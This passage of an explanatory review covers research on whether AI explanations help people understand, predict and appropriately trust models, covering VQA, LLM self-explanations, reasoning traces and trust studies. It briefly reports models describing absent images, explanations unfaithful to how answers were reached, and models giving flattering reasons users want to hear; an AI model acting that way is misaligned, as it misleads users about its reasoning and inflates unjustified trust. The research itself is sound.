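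Explanations seem to have helped a little with the computer-drawn scenes. People rated colour 0.33 points below the average of shapes, materials and scene understanding when they saw no explanations, and 0.65 points below it when they did. For photographs, the gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.09. This is probably because 59 of the 64 questions about computer-drawn scenes mentioned colour, compared with three of the 64 about photographs, so people had more claims about colour to check. This comparison comes from the published averages, and Sieker and colleagues didn't test whether it could be due to chance.

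Developers often evaluate explanations like these automatically, by measuring how closely the wording matches a reference explanation. On one such measure, BERTScore, the explanations scored at most 0.02 lower when the system had received grey pictures, so a developer who relied on that score would hardly have noticed that the colour was missing.

### What the colour study leaves open

Participants judged what the system could do. They didn't rate how well they understood it, so the "illusion" in the paper's title is about the system's competence and not their own. Nor did they predict its answers to new questions. (Researchers have since run prediction tests of this kind with language models.)

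*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, an earlier study by Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), came closer to such a test. It had people rank what a visual question answering model was good at, then compared the rankings with the model's actual performance. Some kinds of explanation made the rankings more accurate, so explanations in this field don't always mislead.

The colour study also made it hard for people to notice a pattern. Participants read instructions about "an AI system", but everyone saw a mixture of items from all three systems, some with grey input and some with colour. The researchers mixed the items so that people wouldn't get used to one setting. But a participant who had just seen "the system" name several colours correctly had good reason to doubt that it was colour-blind. Someone who used one broken system for a week would have a better chance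 of finding the fault.

The selection of items was artificial too. A real system that could not see colour would still answer many questions correctly, whereas here every grey picture came with a wrong answer. The very small *p*-values come from tests that treat more than a thousand ratings per group as independent, although only 80 people gave them. The difference appeared for every system, so it probably isn't a fluke, but its size is less certain than those tests suggest.

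### Other planted defects

In most other studies, people have also had trouble finding a planted defect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend models that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the models relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures, such as a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

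Among people who hadn't heard about such signals, the median rating for defective models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested. Explanations made people more doubtful, the opposite of the result for colour, but not doubtful enough to reject the models. When the researchers warned people about possible signals, only one type of explanation brought the median down to 2. That type measures how much a model relies on a concept named in advance, so it suits people who already know what to look for.

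The two studies' results may differ because these explanations were calculated from the model itself, whereas the visual question answering systems had learned to write sentences that sound like a person's reasons. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found by computation that calculated explanations contain a significant amount of information about an unknown planted signal. If so, part of the difficulty is that people can't extract that information.

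A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict the outputs of a deliberately biased husky-or-wolf classifier. Uninformative explanations made their predictions less accurate than having no explanation did.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, deliberately used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group saw little else, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was accurate, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

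The third group agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the other two. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody fully identified the rule, but Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out anything that would reveal it. A correct feature attribution would have attributed the model's output entirely to race and gender, so the result is a warning about material that only looks like an explanation.

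Baer and colleagues put the defect in the explanation instead of the model. They highlighted the part of a graph that a simulated AI had used, but for some people the highlighting overlapped the correct part by only 85, 70 or 55 per cent. People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than with correct highlighting. Their ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so people with a faulty explanation couldn't rely on their sense of having understood. Baer and colleagues used graphs instead of pictures because people can often solve picture tasks just by looking, as participants in the colour study did when they judged the answers.

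### Newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated the colour experiment with users and a current system. The original used three systems that were already old. Two generated their text with a cut-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the third, PJ-X, dates from 2018. But researchers have tested whether newer systems still describe things they can't see.

Chen and colleagues showed grey pictures to three openly available systems and asked what colour the object in each was. The correct answer was always "gray", but the systems gave it only 15 to 23 per cent of the time. These weren't leading commercial models. The researchers also accepted only one-word answers, so some mistakes may reflect how the systems word their answers.

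Leading models from 2025 went further and described images they hadn't been given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. These descriptions looked no different from the models' descriptions of real images, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from the text alone. The study didn't involve users, but its results give little reason to expect that a newer system's explanation would reveal that input was missing.

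*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Citing green trees as evidence of autumn is presumably such an inconsistency.

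Another approach is to check the explanation for the reader. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, asked people to judge a system's answers about pictures they couldn't see, as a blind user might have to. Some people also saw a score that combined how many of the explanation's visual details a second model could confirm from the picture with how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On one set of questions, people who saw the score were 11 percentage points more accurate in judging the answers than people who saw only the explanation, and they believed wrong answers 15 points less often.

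A check like this would probably catch the yellow cylinder. It would pass "the trees are green" because that is true of the photograph, even though the system could not see colour.

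## Predicting a language model's answers from its own explanations

Since the colour study, researchers have asked people to predict a language model's next answer, a task that study did not include. In this form of forward simulation, a person reads a question, the model's answer and the model's own explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The explanation's counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which it makes this prediction possible.

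*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for explanations in ordinary language. In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

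Chen and colleagues asked people what answer each explanation implied for the follow-up questions, and left out questions for which it implied none. On one set of yes/no questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the implied answer 77 to 84 per cent of the time. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers (about 0.02 at most). But nobody made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell from these figures how much the explanations helped.

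### Bowling with Oscars

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. They used the same set of questions, which require combining a few facts. One was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered "no". Participants then had to predict how it would answer a follow-up question about whether the Oscars would work if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

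In the first phase, people had no other information. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. According to the explanation, pins and Oscars have different purposes, pins have specific dimensions and weights, the different shapes would make the swap impractical, and it would probably damage the Oscars.

This explanation helps less than it seems to. The modified Oscars would have the right shape, which suggests that GPT-4 will now answer "yes". But they would still be film awards, and a bowling ball might still damage them, which suggests "no". Readers can't tell from the explanation which reason mattered most, so they could become surer of either answer, depending on whether they focus on the shape or the purpose.

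Hong and Roth chose 50 original questions and produced follow-ups in seven ways. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote some, with instructions to ask something whose answer they could confidently guess from the first answer. GPT-4 also wrote "if" questions like the one about the Oscars, which change the conditions so as to reverse the correct answer. The other three methods made smaller edits:

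- replacing a key word with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car"
- making a claim stronger or weaker, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds"
- adding a relevant fact to the question

The participants were 28 student volunteers. Most used language models often, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. For each follow-up question, the participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted whether the model would answer "yes" or "no", and wrote a short reason. They had to choose an answer even if they had no idea.

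Their average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. On the study's scale, 3 meant "moderately confident", 4 "confident" and 5 "very confident". Their accuracy went from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
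| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| "If" questions | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added fact | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Stronger or weaker claim | 82% | 84% | +2 |

### How much two points can show

The two-point gain is too small to firmly support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Each row of the table covers 100 questions, so the gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

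Hong and Roth give no margin of error, and an exact one would depend on how many predictions changed between the phases. If 100 changed, 57 for the better and 43 for the worse, the margin would be about 2.8 points either way, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of five. Fewer changes would narrow the margin. But this calculation treats all 700 predictions as independent, when they came from 28 people and concerned only 50 original questions, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The differences between rows are even less certain, since the best result is six more correct answers and the worst is two fewer.

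Tossing a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. Always predicting that the model will repeat its first answer would be right about 54 per cent of the time across the study's full set of follow-ups. People did somewhat better than either before they saw any explanation. They may have known something about GPT-4, or worked out the correct answer themselves and assumed GPT-4 would too.

They did worse than chance on the "if" questions. GPT-4 had written these questions to reverse the original answer, but in the full set the models' answers changed only about half the time. So a person who reasoned sensibly about the new conditions could easily mispredict the model's answer.

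The explanations may not have caused all of the large rise in confidence. The same people apparently judged the same items twice, since the second-phase instructions refer to "the same" original question, and Hong and Roth describe people abandoning a correct first prediction after reading an explanation. By the second time, people had already thought about each question, chosen an answer and written a reason for it, any of which could make them more confident. They also had to rate their confidence "given the Explanation", wording that hints that the explanation should help.

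In the experiments with zippers and helicopters, people who rated their understanding twice with only a typing task in between gave slightly lower ratings the second time. That is some reason to doubt that repetition alone produced a rise of 1.17 points here, although those people had not practised anything related to the ratings. Hong and Roth report no group that saw the items again without explanations. Such a group would also show whether a second look improves accuracy. If it does, even the two-point gain could overstate how much the explanations helped.

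If most of the rise in confidence does come from the explanations, it is an example of inflated confidence. On average, people ended up between "confident" and "very confident" while getting more than a third of their predictions wrong. However, a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

Participants' written reasons show how an explanation can help or mislead. One participant read that a lunch programme gives free or cheaper meals to eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch at school. This explanation contained a criterion that applied to the follow-up question. Another participant read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this comparison as a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

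### When language models make the predictions

Hong and Roth also had two language models predict the answers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, but only two for people. This comparison is unfair because the language models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to answer every time.

Counting declined questions as wrong makes the explanations look considerably more helpful. On follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written, GPT-4.1 attempted 77 per cent without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and 92 per cent with them. Its score on all questions rose from 66 to 81 per cent, but its score on those it attempted rose only from 86 to 88 per cent. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall score would have risen from about 78 to 85 per cent, a gain of 7 points instead of 15. That is still more than people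 gained on the same kind of follow-up question.

The language models weren't good substitutes for the participants, either. Their yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations also comes from predictions by language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For example, a model would decide whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would decide about a patient who differed in one or two details. Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

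A predictor that is already right 90 per cent of the time can't gain more than 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The results ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. For Hong and Roth's participants, the same formula gives (0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 5 per cent. The questions and models were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to assume that people gain as much from explanations as language models do.

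Much of the benefit also seems to depend little on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced 35.9 per cent of the possible improvement and the replacements produced 31.7 per cent. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, which is evidence of some self-knowledge, but never by more than about four percentage points.

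*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found something similar with questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5 mini 24 points better at predicting that model's answers and about 18 points better at predicting other models' answers. The reasoning evidently drew GPT-5 mini's attention to facts in the passage that any model would use.

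That study also tested whether better prose helps. A stock sentence quoting the part of the passage that most influenced the answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When a language model put the selected evidence into more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Brief justifications that the models wrote after answering added 3 to 4 points.

Another problem with using language models as predictors is that they can make little use of the explanations they receive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found this when the predictors were tested on models that sort texts into categories. The predictors seemed mostly to sort the texts themselves, and changed few of their predictions when they received explanations. If the same happens with yes/no questions, these tests could understate how much information an explanation contains, and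 they would still be a poor guide to what a person would learn from it.

Most of these tests use short answers because those are easy to mark. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer text. Explanations helped users predict how a model would summarize news articles, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

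### Why a fluent explanation may not be faithful

Like the systems in the colour study, a language model learns to explain by imitating examples, in this case a very large number of justifications written by people. Developers then train it further to give responses that people approve of, and people can approve of an explanation that doesn't describe the calculations that produced the answer.

An explanation written after the answer can't have contributed to it. When the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning can affect the answer but may omit other influences. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, adds that a model may give a misleading reason because it is inventing facts or telling users what they want to hear.

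Mayne and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 what a car should do if staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

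About 6 to 15 per cent of the explanations examined misled all five predictors. A model that answers differently from one run to the next will sometimes contradict a good explanation, which is one reason *From Plausible to Actionable* gives for distrusting existing tests of faithfulness. But randomness doesn't seem to account for most of the errors. For one model, Qwen3-32B, explanations gave predictors 36 per cent of the possible improvement, while knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would have given them 78 per cent.

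A faithful explanation does not always help people predict a model's answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything by reading it. An explanation can also improve predictions by supplying facts about the subject, even if the model never used them.

### Which sentence made the difference

Reasoning models, a newer type of language model, often write a long text before they answer. It can read like a person thinking aloud, with hesitations and second thoughts. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text affected later ones.

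The researchers used texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving school maths problems. To test whether an early sentence affected a later one, they deleted the early sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had mattered. They switched off the randomness in the models' writing so only the deletion could cause a change.

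In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences the model needed in order to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to write about what it should find first. Another of the four sentences looks like the obvious choice because it restated the problem, including the 60 metres.

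The 80 participants all had university degrees and could earn a bonus for doing well. They answered 50 of these questions and got 29 per cent right, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Nobody reached 50 per cent. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time. Taking longer over a question didn't help. People did better with DeepSeek-R1's texts (38 per cent) than with Qwen-3's (21 per cent), so the difficulty depends partly on the model.

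The test defines what matters narrowly, though. Deleting the restatement may have changed nothing, even if the model needed the 60 metres, because that figure also appeared in the original problem. Removing "let me break this down" can change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. So people were poor at telling which sentences affected the text that followed, but they may still have understood how the arithmetic led to the answer.

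The study also doesn't show that reading the text inflated anyone's sense of understanding, because Levy and colleagues had no comparison group that didn't read it and didn't ask people how confident they were on each question. They did ask people how well they expected to do, and those who expected to do better did not score significantly higher.

Raw reasoning text may be too tiring to read to give people a sense of understanding. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning less predictable and harder to comprehend than any of the alternatives, including summaries of the same reasoning. As with SHAP charts, a tidier version may be more likely to create an illusion of understanding.

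The explanation format people prefer may not be the one that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 people checked reasoning that sometimes contained planted errors, and simple step-by-step text helped them find the errors better than the formats they preferred. Checking an answer differs from predicting one, but it matters in practice because explanations can make people rely more on an AI's wrong predictions, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports.

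## How felt understanding leads to trust and use

Many people would rather have a doctor than an algorithm check a mole for cancer, even if the algorithm is at least as accurate. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that felt understanding is part of the reason. On their account, algorithms compare badly with doctors because people find algorithms hard to understand and overrate how well they understand doctors, whose reasoning they can't see either.

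They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, then a field test with online advertisements. The figures below come from Cadario (2020), a poster on an earlier version of the work with 2,296 participants, so the published figures may differ slightly.

### Who checks the mole

The first experiment adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, their understanding of how either a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then wrote out the steps in order and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm.

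People's ratings of how well they understood the algorithm fell by 0.16 points, about as much as Meyers and colleagues found when people rated devices twice without explaining anything, so there may have been no illusion about the algorithm. Ratings for the doctor fell more than three times as much. But after trying to explain, people still rated their understanding of the doctor 0.69 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Some of that difference may be justified, because people who have had a mole checked may have heard the doctor say what she was looking for.

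In two later experiments, half of the participants saw a short visual explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm makes the diagnosis. One diagram showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of photographs of harmless and cancerous moles. If the mole looked more like the cancerous ones, the algorithm classified it as high risk. All participants also rated how likely they would be to use the service.

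| | Doctor, no explanation | Doctor, with explanation | Algorithm, no explanation | Algorithm, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: felt understanding | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| One experiment: willingness to use | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| The other: felt understanding | 5.20 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 5.92 |
| The other: willingness to use | 5.73 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

In two experiments, the explanations raised felt understanding of the algorithm by about one and a half points, and willingness to use it by 0.70 and 0.83 points. People didn't become less willing to see the doctor. The preference for the doctor disappeared in one experiment but only halved in the other, although people there now felt they understood the doctor and the algorithm almost equally well. Something besides felt understanding must also have made them prefer the doctor.

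None of these ratings measures what people learned. Someone who has seen the diagram knows that the algorithm compares pictures, but not which features of a mole count most or what happens with a blurred photograph. The diagram may also simplify a good deal. If the algorithm is a neural network, it probably learned from pictures of moles during training and doesn't look through them each time someone sends a photograph.

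For the field test, the researchers bought Google search advertisements for SkinVision, a phone app that assesses moles. One advertisement said that the algorithm "checks if skin moles are cancerous moles". The other said that it checks how similar moles are "in shape/size/color to cancerous moles". Over five days Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times, and people clicked on them 698 times. The click rate was 3.29 per cent for the first advertisement and 6.36 per cent for the second.

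That is a large difference for a few extra words, and it comes from people who were searching online and didn't know they were in a study. But nobody asked them how well they understood the app. The second advertisement was also more specific, including in its headline, and people may click on specific wording whether or not it explains anything. A click led only to the app's download page, so the test doesn't show that more people used the app.

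The second advertisement would be just as true of a bad app, because an algorithm that misses half of all melanomas could still work by comparing shape, size and colour.

### Why a judge seems easier to understand than an algorithm

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same difference between people and algorithms in settings other than skin cancer, and tested a possible reason for it. In each of their first three experiments, about 400 people rated how well they understood the way either a person or an algorithm did a job. The jobs were a judge assessing whether a prisoner will reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, and a radiologist reading scans. Half the participants rated their understanding straight away, and the other half had to explain the process first.

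| Who or what decides | Person: rated at once | Person: explained first | Algorithm: rated at once | Algorithm: explained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or algorithm | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter or algorithm | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist or algorithm | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Each participant gave only one rating, so rating twice can't explain these differences. Explaining lowered ratings by about two points for the human decision-makers and about one point for the algorithms. Participants were told to write "GAP" wherever they didn't know something, which may have made both drops larger by prompting them to look for gaps. But everyone who explained got the same instruction, so it can't easily account for the larger drop for humans.

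Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people feel they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones because of projection, the habit of assuming that other people think as we would. People can imagine reading a prisoner's file and forming an opinion of him, so they assume that a judge does something similar and feel that they know how the judge decides. They can't use their own thinking as a guide to an algorithm in this way.

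They tested this by changing how well people thought they could do the judge's job. Some participants read that it is rather easy to tell who will reoffend and that ordinary people are pretty good at it. Others read that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first message raised people's average rating of their understanding of the judge from 3.76 to 4.64, but left their rating for the algorithm at about 4. After everyone had tried to explain, the four groups' ratings no longer differed significantly. Across all participants, understanding of how they themselves would decide correlated more strongly with understanding of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48).

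These results fit projection, but the messages could also have worked more directly. If ordinary people find a task easy, a judge presumably does too, so a reader might reasonably conclude, without imagining herself on the parole board, that there isn't much to understand.

In another experiment, some people wrote about how they differ from a radiologist before rating how well they understood one. Their average rating was 3.25, compared with 4.17 for people who hadn't done this. Writing about how they differ from an algorithm didn't significantly change people's ratings for the algorithm. Again, projection isn't the only possible explanation, since people listing how they differ from a radiologist will probably think of the years of medical training they lack.

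People still showed some illusion when Bonezzi and colleagues disrupted projection, and they don't claim that projection explains all of it. Projection could also reduce trust in human decision-makers. A person who knows he tends to favour people like himself may assume that a recruiter does the same, and trust the recruiter less than an algorithm.

### Splitting a rise in trust into two parts

Willingness to use the skin algorithm rose along with felt understanding, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Researchers often study such questions with mediation analysis, which divides the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't.

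*Can AI Help Explain AI?* applied it to the increases in felt understanding and trust when charts came with text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts covered seven models, including one that predicts heart attacks and one that looks for defects in circuit boards. Each person saw every chart with and without the text, and the researchers varied which came first. After each chart, people rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the model works and whether they trusted its prediction.

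The analysis has four steps:

1. The text raised a person's felt understanding by 0.351 points on average.
2. It raised trust by 0.255 points on average. This is the total effect.
3. People whose felt understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust. Each extra point of felt understanding went with an extra 0.682 points of trust.
4. Multiplying the first figure by the third gives the indirect effect, the part of the rise in trust that goes through felt understanding: 0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239.

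The rest is the direct effect:

0.255 − 0.239 = 0.016

The direct effect is roughly how much trust the analysis predicts a person would gain if the text left her felt understanding unchanged. It was too small to distinguish from zero. To see how uncertain the indirect effect was, the researchers recalculated it for 10,000 random samples of their participants, allowing repeats within each sample. The middle 95 per cent of the results lay between 0.115 and 0.380. About 94 per cent of the rise in trust seems to go through felt understanding. An earlier run with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, gave a similar result, with an indirect effect of 0.254 out of a total of 0.299.

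This doesn't prove that people trusted the models more because they felt they understood them. The first two steps are sound evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled when people saw the text. But they didn't control how much each person's felt understanding rose, so the third step is only a correlation between two ratings that the same person gave on the same page. People may have raised both ratings because they liked the text, or they may have decided that the model was trustworthy and then felt that they understood it.

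This arithmetic is only weak evidence that felt understanding leads to trust, because we can also run it with trust as the cause. The published averages and test statistics imply that the changes in trust and felt understanding had a correlation of roughly 0.77 across participants, and that each extra point of trust went with about 0.88 points of felt understanding. Multiplying the 0.255-point rise in trust by 0.88 gives 0.22, so nearly two thirds of the rise in felt understanding would seem to go through trust. The original direction leaves less unexplained, but that could also result from differences in how reliably people answer the two questions.

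The text also gave people reasons for trust that had little to do with how a model works. In the circuit board example, it told them that similar heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone predict the model's output for another board. Yet felt understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, more than for any of the other six. The charts differed in other ways too, so this is only a hint that praise for a system can make people feel they understand it.

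The study measured understanding only by how much people agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works", and didn't test what they actually understood. The text had six parts, but people spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or they may have skimmed it. Skimming might be enough to raise the ratings, since Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm.

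### Changing felt understanding to see whether trust follows

A stronger test would change felt understanding without changing anything else that affects trust, and then measure trust. An experiment in the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* came closer. Its 300 participants imagined they had applied for a job and failed a video screening. They rated how well they understood the way the videos were assessed and how much they would trust the decision.

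| Who or what assessed the video | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after writing about how they differ from one | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

Having people write about how they differ from a recruiter lowered their felt understanding by about a point and their trust by 0.42 points. They had learned nothing new about how recruiters assess videos, which is some evidence that trust depends on felt understanding even when actual understanding stays the same. But thinking about how someone differs from you could also directly lower your trust in them.

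In the mediation analysis of this experiment, people trusted the recruiter 1.18 points more than the algorithm, but only 0.44 points of that went through felt understanding. The other 0.74 points must have had other sources, perhaps a belief that the recruiter was fairer or more likely to notice their strengths. Felt understanding explained little more than a third of the difference in trust between a person and an algorithm, but nearly all of the difference between the same chart with and without text.

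In medicine, too, the evidence for a link is mixed. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI* reports that patients trusted an AI service for preparing intravenous drugs less than a human one, and suggests that lower felt understanding may be the reason. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations didn't significantly change professionals' trust in a model or how well they felt they understood it. Most already viewed its recommendations favourably without an explanation, which left less room for improvement.

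*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that people followed an AI's advice on prescriptions about as often with an explanation as without one. Several participants said the features the AI relied on didn't seem physiologically plausible. An explanation can give experts a reason to doubt the system, while lay people might see only that the system has reasons for its advice. Felt understanding may also matter less for tools people already use, since lowering it did not change use of ChatGPT in one experiment.

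### Accepting wrong answers

If felt understanding does raise trust, it matters whether people place the extra trust in right answers or wrong ones. The studies of moles, judges and charts can't show which, because their participants didn't have to decide whether a particular output was correct.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people that decision, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow a discussion of the problems but would rarely be able to solve them. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were right, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

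There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning that the model had written before answering
- a summary of that reasoning
- a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against the answer

After judging each answer, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it.

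| What people saw | Found it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People most often found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it after seeing the answer, so it couldn't be a record of what DeepSeek-R1 did. People least often found the full reasoning helpful, although DeepSeek-R1 had written it on the way to its answer. Even that text may not faithfully show how the model reached the answer. The group given the one-sided explanation also accepted wrong answers most often.

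In a study by Palod and colleagues, people given any of four explanations were better on average at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That difference was 15 points with the summary, 16 with the one-sided explanation and 21 with either the full reasoning or the two-sided explanation. These figures are more favorable to the other explanations than the paper's conclusion, which is that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

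Palod and colleagues also say that explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But the group with no explanation had the highest rate, at 47.3 per cent, while the groups with explanations ranged from 40.9 to 43.9 per cent. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same limits.

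None of these differences is reliable. Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, and by more if some people tended to accept everything. The figures for wrong answers range only from 46.9 to 58.0 per cent, which is too narrow to show which explanation is safest, or to show firmly that any explanation helped.

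The link between finding an explanation helpful and accepting the answer was much stronger. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. With the full reasoning, then, a feeling of understanding went with much more trust but worse judgement. It went with better judgement for the one-sided and two-sided explanations, where people judged 60 and 64 per cent of the answers correctly, respectively, when they found them helpful, and 50 and 51 per cent when they didn't.

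Here too, each person judged whether the answer was right before saying whether the explanation was helpful. Some people may have called the explanation helpful because they had just decided that the answer was right.

### Unjustified reluctance and unjustified trust

One reasonable view is that an explanation that raises felt understanding removes an obstacle that shouldn't have been there. Cadario and colleagues note that medical AI is cheap to provide widely and often outperforms doctors. If patients avoid it because they wrongly believe that they understand doctors, some will get worse care, or none. People also seem to apply a double standard. In experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, participants thought that an algorithm should have to explain its decisions more than a judge, recruiter or radiologist should. The researchers ask whether it makes sense to hold accurate algorithms to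 a standard that less accurate people don't have to meet.

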